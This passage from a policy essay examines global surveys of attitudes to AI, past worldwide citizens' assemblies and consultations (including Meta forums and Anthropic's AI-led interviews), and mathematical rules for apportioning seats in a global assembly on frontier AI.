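The link between familiarity with AI and enthusiasm for it within a country also need not hold between countries. Pew Research Center found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Pew also found that awareness rises with national income, and that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI. Yet Americans, who live in a richer country, are more concerned than Indians. Enthusiasm may also lead to familiarity, if people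 who like the technology choose to read about it.

Trust in government fits the regional pattern better. Someone who expects officials to control AI has less reason to worry about it, and Southeast Asians combine high trust with high optimism. But general confidence in the country's future could produce both the trust and the optimism. In some places, people may also hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer. In seven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Niger and Tajikistan, Gallup did not ask people how much they thought their government cared about them (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology*, 2026).

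Part of the gap may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos acknowledges that its samples in several countries are more urban, educated or prosperous than the population, which could make the public there look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* recruits through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. The project calls its sample representative of the globe, but roughly a quarter of the world's people are offline and could not take part. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists the project among those that often assume a survey can capture diverse perspectives and their cultural context.

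Polls in richer countries have sampling problems too. In the 2025 World Risk Poll, the median response rate was 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 12% in Northern America, but 70% or more in the three regions of sub-Saharan Africa. Weighting can correct a sample's mix of ages and sexes, but it can't fully correct the results if people who dislike technology are also more likely to refuse to talk to a pollster. In China, the larger host state, Gallup used a web panel that people had chosen to join, so nobody can calculate a conventional margin of error for the results there.

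People also answer surveys differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale, while others tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Suppose half the people in each of two countries are more concerned than excited, but in one country a third of them say "equally both". A poll would then report 50% in one country and 33% in the other, although people in both felt the same. People who give no answer can also skew the comparison. If 30% of Indians had declined to answer, the 19% who were more concerned would be 27% of those with an opinion. Translation could add further differences.

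None of these explanations is strong enough to justify dismissing the gaps. Optimism in Southeast Asia appears in several surveys, and Eastern Asia was optimistic in 2021, as South Korea was in 2025. It is safer to conclude that national moods differ than to rely on the exact size of the gaps.

### People missing from the polls

Better figures may come from Gallup's 2026 World Poll, which covers AI in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho say that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI existed before it. Gallup did ask a single question for the World Risk Poll in 2021, but Lau and Nugroho's claim is fair for current, detailed evidence. The new poll skips the questions on attitudes for anyone who has never heard of AI. In the median country of the Pew survey, 14% of adults said they had heard nothing about it. These people can still lose their savings to an AI agent, but leaving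 them out would make a country's average reflect only its better-informed residents.

A survey can also cover most of the world's people while omitting most countries. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covers 21 countries that are home to 63% of the world's population, which leaves out some three billion people in more than 170 other countries.

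Even Gallup's much wider network has gaps where people are poor or at war. For the 2025 World Risk Poll, Gallup left out areas with about 30% of Ethiopia's population, 29% of Somalia's and 23% of Mali's, mainly because interviewers would have been unsafe. It did not interview anyone in Gaza. In India the excluded areas held less than 10% of the population, but each percentage point represents more than 14 million people. In the Gulf states, migrant workers could take part only if they spoke one of the languages offered. Everywhere, the poll excluded children under 15 and people in prisons, barracks and other institutions.

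The 140 countries and territories did not include Afghanistan, Sudan, Yemen, Haiti, North Korea, Barbados, the Marshall Islands or any other Pacific island state.

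## Ways to convene a public from the whole world

Even a poll that reached all those places would record what people think before they have heard the arguments. Some organisers have gone further by gathering about a hundred people from around the world in one online assembly, holding meetings in dozens of countries on the same day, or consulting thousands of people through a technology company. Some of the company consultations concerned AI, but none of these exercises covered when a developer may train or release a frontier model.

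### The first global assembly, 2021

The first global citizens' assembly met online between 7 October and 18 December 2021. Civil society groups ran it and asked the members how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), it combined a core assembly of 100 people with community assemblies and a "cultural wave". To find the 100, the organisers chose points on a population map by lottery, and an organisation near each point recruited candidates.

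According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of experts chose the question and prepared an information booklet. Assembly members also watched recorded talks, considered possible futures and developed principles for policymakers. They spent 68 hours on this, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator and a notetaker. Plans later published by Global Assembly list 98 members and a team of more than 50 people supporting the sessions.

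The result was a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth. Members presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, on 1 November, according to Global Assembly. They had first met only 25 days earlier, which left little time to learn about the subject and agree on a text. They were still meeting five weeks after the conference ended.

In *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), Curato, Chalaye and colleagues evaluated the assembly using 48 interviews, member surveys, transcripts and direct observation. The evaluators had no part in decisions about the project, but their lead institution, a research centre at the University of Canberra, was a founding partner of the assembly, and Curato had chaired one of its advisory committees. They chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so they learned less about how the assembly worked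 for members with a degree and a good internet connection.

The evaluators found that members came from very different backgrounds but expressed a fairly narrow range of views. Most statements called for fairer and more urgent action on climate change. Few members challenged economic growth under capitalism or doubted that climate change was real. The evaluators thought the experts had helped narrow the range of views.

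Members also did more learning than deliberating. Many saw the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates, and because the talks were recorded, they had little chance to question the experts. They were most engaged when they made videos or songs about their own experience of climate change. Some obstacles were beyond the organisers' control, including power cuts, weak internet and streets that were unsafe in the evening. Members who spoke no English depended on translation of uneven quality.

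An assembly on frontier AI would need live witnesses even more, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, while climate scientists agree on the main facts. A member might hear one expert put the chance at 1% and another at 20%. If she couldn't ask both how they reached their figures, she would have little to judge them by except how confident each sounded.

The assembly had little effect on governments. Guterres praised it as a practical way to speed up climate action, but Curato and colleagues found that it struggled to influence negotiations and policies. In July 2026 a commentary in the Italian magazine Internazionale conceded to sceptics that the declaration had achieved nothing, and blamed politicians for that.

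### The food assembly of 2026

Some of the same people went on to found a permanent body, the Global Citizens' Assembly, which they launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first assembly concerned food and climate. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* sets out the process:

1. In September 2025 an algorithm picked 105 places at random, favouring populous areas and, slightly, those most vulnerable to climate change.
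2. By December, regional teams had looked for a trusted community organisation near each place to recruit between five and ten candidates.
3. In early January 2026 a second algorithm chose one candidate per place, so that together the members resembled the world's population in gender, age and education.
4. From 17 January to 14 March the members met online for 14 three-hour sessions, in working groups arranged by time zone. They began with their own experience and expert evidence, then compared possible futures, and finally drafted recommendations after considering who would gain and lose from each.
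5. From March the organisers took the recommendations to governments and other institutions.

Assembly members spent 42 hours on the task, about 40% less than in 2021. The organisers paid them for their time. A local host helped each member with translation and practical problems, so adding a member meant finding and supporting another host organisation. This helps explain why such an assembly stays small, though Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* defends the size by arguing that people talk better in a smaller group.

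The members agreed on 22 "Calls to Action", each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice, although most now reward the size of the operation. They also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. Support for that position changed by 29 percentage points during the sessions, including among people from livestock-farming communities. They rejected the idea that shoppers should carry the burden, and called for binding standards and penalties for companies that profit from deforestation.

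That account comes from Rich Wilson, who leads the Iswe Foundation and helped establish the assembly. He takes the change of opinion as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. He may be right, but evaluators of the 2021 assembly traced similar agreement partly to the influence of experts. To rule out that influence in 2026, someone independent would need to examine who gave evidence and what members heard against the proposals. So far, most public information about the assembly comes from its organisers and their allies.

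The organisers had designed it to support Brazil's presidency of COP30, the climate conference of November 2025, and chose food partly because Brazil is a major producer. But the first session took place two months after the conference. The members could finish their work without rushing, unlike those of 2021, but had no summit to present the result to. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers shared it with policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June. Wilson said the proposals were also intended to feed into the UN climate process.

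### World Wide Views: one day in many countries

The Danish Board of Technology, which advises on technology and public participation, developed a cheaper format called World Wide Views, the best-known example of linked national panels. The Board and its partners prepared an information booklet, short videos and a list of questions. Partner organisations in each country translated the material and recruited about a hundred people with varied backgrounds. On the chosen day, participants watched the videos, discussed each theme at small tables with a moderator, and voted individually. The partners published the votes online almost immediately so anyone could compare countries.

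| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | UN conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Global warming | 38 | About 4,000 | Copenhagen |
| September 2012 | Biodiversity | 25 | About 3,000 | Hyderabad |
| June 2015 | Climate and energy | 76 | About 10,000 | Paris |

Nobody had to travel abroad, and people in each room could speak a language they knew. National partners generally had to raise much of the money, which spread the cost but made it harder to include countries where no organisation had funds.

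In 2009 more than 90% of participants wanted governments to reach a climate deal in Copenhagen that December. Governments left without a binding treaty, and researchers who followed the project found little sign that it had influenced those governments. The organisers had better access in 2015, when the UN climate secretariat helped launch the event and they could present the results to negotiators in Bonn and Paris. The Paris Agreement followed in December, but governments had been negotiating it for years, so it is hard to say what the votes contributed.

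The votes can reveal large differences between countries but not small ones. Even if each panel were a simple random sample of 100 people, the margin of error on the difference between two countries would be about 14 points (√2 × the 10-point margin for one panel). If 60% of a Kenyan panel and 50% of an American one wanted to delay the release of a new AI model, the difference could easily be due to chance.

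Voting on set questions also restricts what participants can propose. Someone who would accept a model's release only if its developer first paid into a compensation fund could not vote for that condition unless the organisers had offered it as an option. The 2009 event partly solved this by giving participants a session to write their own recommendations, but nobody could add those to the questions other countries had already answered.

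### Meta's community forums

Meta has used deliberative polling, which Zeguo used to consult its residents in 2005. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. They can then compare the two sets of answers to see how opinions changed.

In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) calls it probably the largest deliberative exercise ever. Meta counts 6,488 participants in 32 countries, while the lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports more than 6,300. Either figure averages about 200 people per country, twice as many as on a typical World Wide Views panel.

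Meta says the guiding question was how far owners of such platforms are responsible for protecting people from bullying and harassment. That was a fair question for a company to ask about its own service, and people could have told Meta that it was doing too little. But the question presupposed that the service would exist. A developer that ran a forum on frontier AI in the same way could ask how to release its next model without asking whether to release it at all.

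Meta's forums on AI were much smaller. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should deal with users, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. A year later, participants discussed AI agents, including how they should offer users "proactive, personalized experiences". There were 887 participants, in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to an online copy of Meta's list, *community forums*. These forums gave people in poorer countries a chance to influence a product they might use, but did not cover the dangers of building more capable systems.

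### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic has reached more people by having AI conduct the interviews. In one week of December 2025, it invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to talk to a version of Claude instructed to interview them. Claude asked each person a set list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then categorized the answers and selected quotations, which staff checked before publication.

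The follow-up questions drew out reasons that a multiple-choice poll would have missed. For example, some people first said they wanted to work faster, then explained when asked why that they wanted more time with their families. But nobody heard expert evidence or another participant's objections, so the interviews collected opinions very quickly but gave people little reason to revise them.

Respondents most often worried about AI being unreliable (27%) and about its effects on jobs and the economy (22%). About 13% mentioned malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 7% mentioned extinction or a system that nobody could control. These figures do not measure how many people fear a catastrophe, because the interviewer first asked what people hoped AI would do for them and then how its development might conflict with that hope or with their values. Someone who wanted help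 with paperwork might never have thought to mention extinction. Still, 7% is more than 5,000 people, and anyone planning an assembly on AI risk could learn from their reasons.

All the participants had accounts with Anthropic. About 23,000 of them, or 29%, lived in North America, which has roughly 5% of the world's people. About 2,000, or 2.5%, lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the interviews largely missed people in the larger host state. They also missed people everywhere who avoid AI or have no internet connection.

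Anthropic controlled every stage of the interviews, from the invitation to the published summary. It says they inform its research and help shape how it builds Claude. Its announced next steps include a study of whether Claude improves users' lives over time. These are reasonable ways for a company to use research, but they give participants no way to make Anthropic act on what they said. The public may also doubt a company's summary of its own consultation. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

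### Five options for consulting the world on AI

In 2024 Connected by Data, which had run the British People's Panel the year before, considered how a worldwide public could deliberate on AI. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options:

- **Review of summits and scientific reports.** Citizens could, for example, study the annual report of the UN's scientific panel and put questions to the governments that meet to discuss it.
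- **An independent global assembly on AI.** The 2021 climate assembly is the nearest precedent.
- **Distributed dialogues.** Organisers would hold discussions in many places around the world, much as World Wide Views did.
- **A collective intelligence process.** Technology would help gather and combine the views of large numbers of people.
- **AI as a topic in other deliberations.** A national assembly on health might spend a weekend on medical AI.

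A review would have a ready audience in the UN's yearly Dialogue, but the citizens taking part would have to respond to what the experts had chosen to cover, which could not include military AI. An independent assembly could set its own question but, like the 2021 assembly, would then have to find someone willing to act on the answer. Adding AI to deliberations already under way would probably cost least. However, this suits local uses of AI better than frontier risk, which would be hard to explain in a weekend set aside for another subject.

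In March 2025, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the Global Citizens' Assembly planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. They argued that national regulation mostly reacts to harm after it happens, and they wanted AI companies and governments to help design the assembly. By early 2026, however, the assembly's members were discussing food instead of AI.

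Work on AI continued on a smaller scale. In March 2026 Connected by Data, the Iswe Foundation and the Swiss foreign ministry brought together more than 50 people online to plan a "citizens' track", a regular way for public deliberation to feed into the UN's Dialogue on AI and the international AI summits. They planned a position paper, a collection of earlier cases and a presence in Geneva that July. Internazionale noted that when the Dialogue met there, it was still not an assembly in which ordinary people took part directly.

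Some people at the planning meeting warned that a consultation could hear only from those who already had the interest, time and money to take part. Some of them suspected that the wish for ever larger numbers copied the thinking of big technology companies. Others disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees, as the Belgian AI panel had done.

### Landemore's three tiers

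The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has helped design citizens' assemblies, would have preferred a long process of meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly. In August 2026 she argued that there might not be time for this. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with the fastest method and adding slower ones for as long as time allows.

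In the first tier, the leading AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report around a billion monthly users of their AI products. The companies' models would combine the answers into a draft "global constitution" within months, with results for each region so that disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. The third tier would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The UN could then convene a final global assembly to ratify, amend or replace what the faster tiers had produced.

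Landemore concedes that a text based on the first tier would have "limited legitimacy", because its contributors might not represent humanity, but argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But in many countries women had to campaign for decades to get the vote. If AI is moving too fast for a proper assembly now, the people the draft left out may not have decades to correct it.

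Landemore acknowledges that the models are not neutral either. She cites a comparison by The Economist in which 25 frontier models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in an 88-country survey. A model that condensed a billion answers could skew the summary towards its own values, and nobody could easily check how. She suggests having several companies' models debate the draft, which would at least leave a record of positions taken and dropped. A debate would help if one model were biased, but less if all the models shared the bias, and a few laboratories would still control them.

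The order of the tiers is also a problem, because people who receive a finished draft tend to edit it and may never ask whether it covers the right subjects. If the companies' chatbots did not ask about pausing development, a later assembly would have to raise the subject itself. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the draft becomes hard to change, but that depends on someone paying for them after the companies already have a text they can use. The companies could partly avoid this by publishing only the arguments they had gathered and letting people who had discussed those arguments write the first draft.

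Her constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She also expects that a country or company that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. However, the United States and its largest firms control much of that research and computing power, so they would have to agree to penalise themselves.

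### Comparing speed, depth, reach and control

| Exercise | Time taken | What each participant did | Reach | Who set the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assembly, 2021 | 11 weeks of sessions | 68 hours of learning and discussion | About 100 people | A committee of experts |
| Food assembly, 2026 | About 6 months from lottery to recommendations | 42 hours of learning and discussion | 105 people, more than 60 countries | Organisers working with Brazil |
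| World Wide Views, 2015 | One day, after long preparation | A day of discussion and voting | About 10,000 people, 76 countries | The Danish Board of Technology and partners |
| Meta forum, 2022 | Held within weeks of its announcement | Small-group discussion between two surveys | 6,488 people, 32 countries | Meta, working with Stanford |
| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | One week | One conversation with an AI | 80,508 people, 159 countries | Anthropic |

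Suppose a government wanted to know whether frontier models should pass an outside audit before release. AI interviews could collect tens of thousands of reasons for and against within a week, quickly enough to affect a release the following month. Linked national panels would better show how opinion differed between countries after people had discussed the question. Only a longer assembly would give members time to write a rule of their own, but about a hundred members from the whole world would be too few to measure opinion reliably in any one country.

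An assembly could work faster than the 2026 one, which spent about four of its six months finding members and only two holding sessions. If a permanent body recruited members before it knew the exact question, it could answer within about two months and time the answer for the UN's yearly Dialogue.

A company could host a consultation on its platform without controlling it. An independent committee could write the questions, and outside researchers could analyse the transcripts with names removed. The company would supply the software and access to its users, and would have to agree in advance that others could publish the results without its approval.

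## Dividing the seats among the world's people

Organisers who recruit an assembly in advance have to decide how many members should come from each country. The United Nations has 193 member states, so an assembly of 100 cannot include someone from each. Organisers can treat people as equals, treat states as equals, compromise between the two, or give more seats to those in greater danger.

### Seats in proportion to population

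Under a proportional rule, a country gets *S* × *N*/*W* seats, where *S* is the size of the assembly, *N* the country's population and *W* the world's. Everyone on Earth then has the same chance of a seat. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED based on UN projections, puts the world's population in 2026 at 8.30 billion, so an assembly of 100 would have one seat for every 83 million people.

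Only 19 of 193 states have enough people for a full seat, according to the national figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*. Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *To what extent would populous countries like India and China be able* rejects dividing seats in proportion to population because it would marginalise most countries. The campaign calculates that the 128 least populous states would hold around 8% of the seats, but those states also have about 8% of the world's people. Each of their residents would have the same chance of a seat as an Indian, so the objection makes sense only if states have a claim to seats apart from their populations.

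### Equal seats for every state

If states do have such a claim, each should get *S*/193 seats, or about half a seat in an assembly of 100. In practice, 100 states would send one person each and the others would wait for the next assembly. The UN General Assembly also treats states equally, giving each one vote. The best argument for this rule in an assembly on AI risk is that every state has its own laws, banks and hospitals, and a member from each would know things about them that no other member knew.

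The rule gives people very unequal representation. The 97 least populous states could form a majority with only 3.4% of the world's people. A resident of the Marshall Islands (population about 35,000) would be 42,000 times as likely to get a seat as a resident of India. World Wide Views had a milder version of this inequality because it aimed for about a hundred participants from each participating country.

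### The European Parliament's compromise

Degressive proportionality gives larger populations more seats, but fewer seats per person. The European Union's treaties require it for the European Parliament, where each country must have between 6 and 96 seats. *Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament* (2011) quotes the definition that the Parliament's constitutional committee proposed in 2007. Under that definition, each member from a more populous state must represent more citizens than each member from a less populous one, and no state may have more seats than a more populous state.

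This definition permits very different results. Ramírez González points out in *The Composition of the European Parliament* that giving 26 seats to each of the 28 states then in the EU would have satisfied it.

In 2011 a group of mathematicians led by Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a precise formula, the Cambridge Compromise. Every state gets the same number of base seats and the rest are shared out by population, with fractions rounded up. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) adapts the formula to 27 states. Each starts with five seats and gets another for every 890,000 citizens or part of that number:

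seats = 5 + ⌈*N* / 890,000⌉, up to a maximum of 96

(The brackets mean "round up".) A country of 10 million people would get 5 + 12 = 17 seats, or one for every 590,000 people. Germany, with about 82 million, would get 98 by the formula, but the maximum cuts this to 96, or one for every 850,000. This version also protected states from losing seats they already had.

The Parliament has not adopted the formula, and its composition still depends on negotiation. When the mathematicians' proposal came up for debate, only one speaker besides the member in charge of the file supported it, according to *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011). The original formula would have taken seats from middle-sized countries, which *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) identifies as a major obstacle.

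A world assembly of 100 could not use this method as it stands, because one base seat per state would take 193 seats. An assembly of 1,000 would have 807 seats left to divide by population, and rounding up would give the Marshall Islands a second seat. If the assembly also kept the European maximum of 96 seats in 700, the Marshall Islands would have at least 600 times as many seats per person as India.

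### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed another degressive rule, under which a country's weight depends on the square root of its population:

seats = *S* × √*N* / (the sum of √*N* over all states)

Machover (2007), in *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, explains that Penrose designed it for the UN General Assembly, which he hoped would become part of a federal world government. He wanted citizens of every country to have equal power when they vote at home and their delegation then casts all its votes together. The argument has four steps:

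1. A citizen affects the result only if her vote decides the national result and her country's delegation then decides the result in the assembly.
2. If everyone votes as if by tossing a coin, her chance of deciding a vote among *N* people is roughly 0.8/√*N*.
3. With many delegations and no dominant one, the chance that her delegation decides the result is roughly proportional to its weight, *w*.
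4. Her power is therefore proportional to *w*/√*N*, which is the same in every country if *w* is proportional to √*N*.

India has 21 times as many people as the United Kingdom, so a Briton's chance of deciding the vote at home is 4.6 times an Indian's. If delegations were weighted by population, India's would be 21 times as powerful as Britain's, and each Indian would have 4.6 times a Briton's power. The square-root rule gives India 4.6 times Britain's weight, so the two citizens have equal power.

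The coin-tossing assumption is doubtful. In an electorate of 100 million coin-tossers, a party's share of the vote would typically differ from 50% by about 0.005 percentage points, so almost every election would be extremely close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that a voter's chance of deciding an election is roughly proportional to 1/*N*, not 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. If so, weights proportional to population are "basically fair", and the square-root rule gives people in large countries too little influence.

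A second argument for the rule is that it minimises the expected gap between a council's vote and the popular vote. According to *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, this result also assumes that people vote independently of one another. Residents of one country who follow the same parties and news are unlikely to vote independently.

Even if Penrose's assumption were correct, his argument would not apply to an assembly chosen by lot. Nobody holds a national vote first, and members from the same country don't have to vote together, so five Indian members could split three to two. A person's chance of affecting the result is her chance of getting a seat multiplied by the chance that one member's vote decides the matter. The second chance is the same for every member, so equal power requires an equal chance of a seat, which means allocating seats in proportion to population.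 Under the square-root rule, a Marshallese person would be about 205 times as likely as an Indian to get a seat.

The same reasoning applies to linked national panels of 100 people that each report a single yes or no. In a country of *N* people, a resident's chance of joining the panel is 100/*N*, and a member's chance of deciding its verdict doesn't depend on the country's size. The panels would therefore need weights proportional to *N* to give everyone equal power. Penrose's case would be stronger if each country's members had to follow the result of a national referendum, but they would then have little reason to deliberate.

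Organisers could still choose the square-root rule for a different purpose, which is to hear from more countries.

### Seats according to exposure

Exposure weighting follows from the idea that influence should be proportional to stake. If *e* is the risk to a country's average resident relative to an American's, and *N* is the country's population, then the country's share of the seats is *e* × *N* divided by the sum of *e* × *N* over all countries.

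The food assembly of 2026 used a mild form of this rule for places threatened by climate change. Its organisers could draw on decades of research into droughts and floods, but nobody has comparable evidence of which places frontier AI threatens.

### One hundred seats under each rule

The table applies the rules to seven countries. It rests on these assumptions:

- Populations are Worldometer's figures for 2026, which restate UN estimates and count territories such as Hong Kong separately.
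- The equal, square-root and European rules cover only the 193 UN members. The other rules cover everyone.
- Fractions stay as they are. A country with 0.8 seats would average 80 members over 100 assemblies.
- The European column keeps the proportions of the 700-seat proposal. About 19 of the 100 seats are divided equally among states, the rest follow population, and no country gets more than 13.7. It leaves out the rounding up and the protection against losses.
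- The exposure columns reuse the two invented hospital attacks from the discussion of who has a claim to be heard. In column A, people in low- and middle-income countries other than China face four times an American's risk. In column B, they face half of it.

| Country | Population (millions) | Proportional | Equal | Square root | European | Exposure A | Exposure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
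| India | 1,477 | 17.8 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 13.3 |
| China | 1,413 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 25.4 |
| United States | 349 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Nigeria | 242 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Brazil | 214 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Marshall Islands | 0.035 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

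Of the two degressive rules, the European method takes about four seats from India and the square-root rule takes 13. Exposure weighting is the least stable rule, since changing one assumption about hospitals raises China's seats from 6 to 25. Only equality between states gives the Marshall Islands much chance of a seat, although the islanders have more experience than most people of a distant government taking risks with their lives.

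Organisers who chose the square-root rule for its variety could correct for its over-representation of smaller countries by giving each Indian member's vote more weight than each British member's when they report the votes. Reweighting makes the result less precise. By a standard approximation, 100 members chosen under the square-root rule and reweighted would be about as informative as 50 chosen in proportion to population.

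### What a hundred people can represent

A single assembly chosen by lottery will not match even these averages. If organisers make *n* independent draws and a country has a share *s* of the world's people, its chance of getting no seat is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For the United Kingdom, with 0.84% of the world's people, that is about 43% in an assembly of 100. India would certainly have members, but could easily have anywhere from 10 to 25. Organisers can prevent such swings by fixing each large country's number of seats in advance and using the lottery only to decide who fills them.

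| | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United Kingdom gets no seat | 43% | 0.02% |
| Chance that the Marshall Islands get no seat | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| UN member states with a seat, on average | about 41 | about 114 |
| 95% margin of error for a view held by 10% of people | 6 points | 2 points |

The last row uses the formula 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *p* = 0.1. If one person in ten worldwide wanted to ban frontier AI, an assembly of 100 would usually start with between 4 and 16 members who held that view. It would almost certainly include at least one, so other members could hear the case for a ban. But if 12 members supported a ban, the organisers couldn't tell whether that view was more popular worldwide than one held by 8 members.

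The food assembly's 105 members came from 60 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders. An unadjusted lottery of the world's population would have drawn that many members from about 42 countries on average, so the organisers' adjustments seem to have spread the seats more widely. More than two-thirds of UN member states still had nobody there.

A larger assembly is more representative but harder to run. The organisers of the 2021 climate assembly hoped to draw 1,000 places by lottery in future, according to Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants*. In groups of five, 1,000 members would need 200 facilitators at once. Campaign for UN Parliamentary Assembly's *How many delegates would a Parliamentary Assembly at the UN comprise?* puts the limit for efficient work at between 700 and 900 members. That limit is for a parliament, whose full-time politicians have staff and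 party leaders to organise them. A lay assembly would probably become unwieldy at a smaller size, unless it did most of its work in separate groups.

### Regions, languages and incomes

Since an assembly of 100 can't represent 193 states, organisers might do better to divide the seats among larger or different groups. Regions are the easiest to count. From INED's totals, 100 seats in proportion to population would go as follows:

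| Region | Share of the world's people | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.6% | 59 |
| Africa | 19.1% | 19 |
| Europe | 9.0% | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.1% | 8 |
| Northern America | 4.7% | 5 |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 0 |

Each region first gets the whole number of seats in its share, and the three seats left over go to the regions with the largest remaining fractions. Oceania narrowly loses the last one to Asia. The 2021 assembly came close to these proportions, with 60% of its members from Asia and 17% from Africa, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. Regional quotas ensure that Africans aren't missing by chance, but all 19 African members could still come from Nigeria, Ethiopia and Egypt.

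Quotas for countries and regions miss groups without a country of their own. More than 80 million people speak Telugu, enough for about one seat, but most of them live in two Indian states, and India's 18 members might not include a Telugu speaker. Quotas by language would correct this and help organisers plan interpretation. But many people speak several languages, so organisers would have to decide whether a Nigerian who speaks Hausa and English fills a Hausa seat or an English one.

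Income may matter more than nationality for some questions about AI. A software engineer in Lagos could have more in common with one in London than with a Nigerian farmer, and a quota for Nigeria wouldn't stop the engineer from taking the farmer's place. WCA, a proposed global citizens' assembly, sets targets for income bands, and 122 of its 171 members would live on $10 a day or less. UNA-UK reports that 70% of the members in 2021 did. Incomes are harder to check than addresses, though, and a farmer's can change from one harvest to the next.

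*How to constitute global citizens' forums* compares random selection with alternatives such as choosing people for the variety of their views or for how much an issue affects them, and recommends combining methods. On AI, organisers could use a short survey to make sure the assembly includes people who want developers to stop, people who want them to hurry and people who have never heard of them. The 2021 assembly did something similar for climate change, and 32% of its members did not consider it a crisis. Each added quota makes it harder to find a group that meets them all. Six regions, two sexes, three age groups and five income bands already produce 180 combinations, more than the assembly has seats.

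### People outside the system of states

A rule based on UN membership would leave out Taiwan, which has 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It would also leave out about 5.7 million Palestinians. A lottery of places avoids this problem because it can select Taipei or Gaza without anyone having to decide whose territory each belongs to.

The UN refugee agency has counted about 4.4 million stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, and believes the true number is higher. In proportion to their numbers, they would get 0.05 of a seat. They may have more to fear from automated border checks or identity systems than citizens do, since they have no consulate to call when a system rejects them. That is a good reason to hear them on how governments use AI, but a weaker reason to give them extra seats when the risk is a catastrophe that could strike anyone.

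The UN estimates that there are around 476 million Indigenous people, who would deserve nearly six seats in 100 by population alone. A fair lottery should include about that many without any special rule, provided recruiters reach remote villages. But a few individuals could not represent thousands of separate peoples, because being Indigenous does not give a Quechua farmer from Peru the authority to speak for the Saami.

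### Seats for the host states

Under the proportional rule, Americans and Chinese would together hold 21 of the 100 seats. If each person in those two groups counted double, they would hold 35, and if each counted half, they would hold 12.

Extra seats for Americans might make the assembly's report more useful, because Congress could more easily dismiss a report with four American contributors than one with 20. The geographer Joseph Schwartzberg once proposed a similar compromise for voting at the UN, in which each state's vote would be the average of its shares of population, membership and payments to the UN budget. By his figures, the United States would have had the largest vote, at about 9%. Such a formula for AI might count a country's computing power, but that would reward host states for the concentration of power that makes a worldwide assembly necessary.

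There is also a case for giving the host states fewer seats, because they have more power over the developers and receive more of the profits. But halving China's seats would punish ordinary Chinese people for power they don't have.

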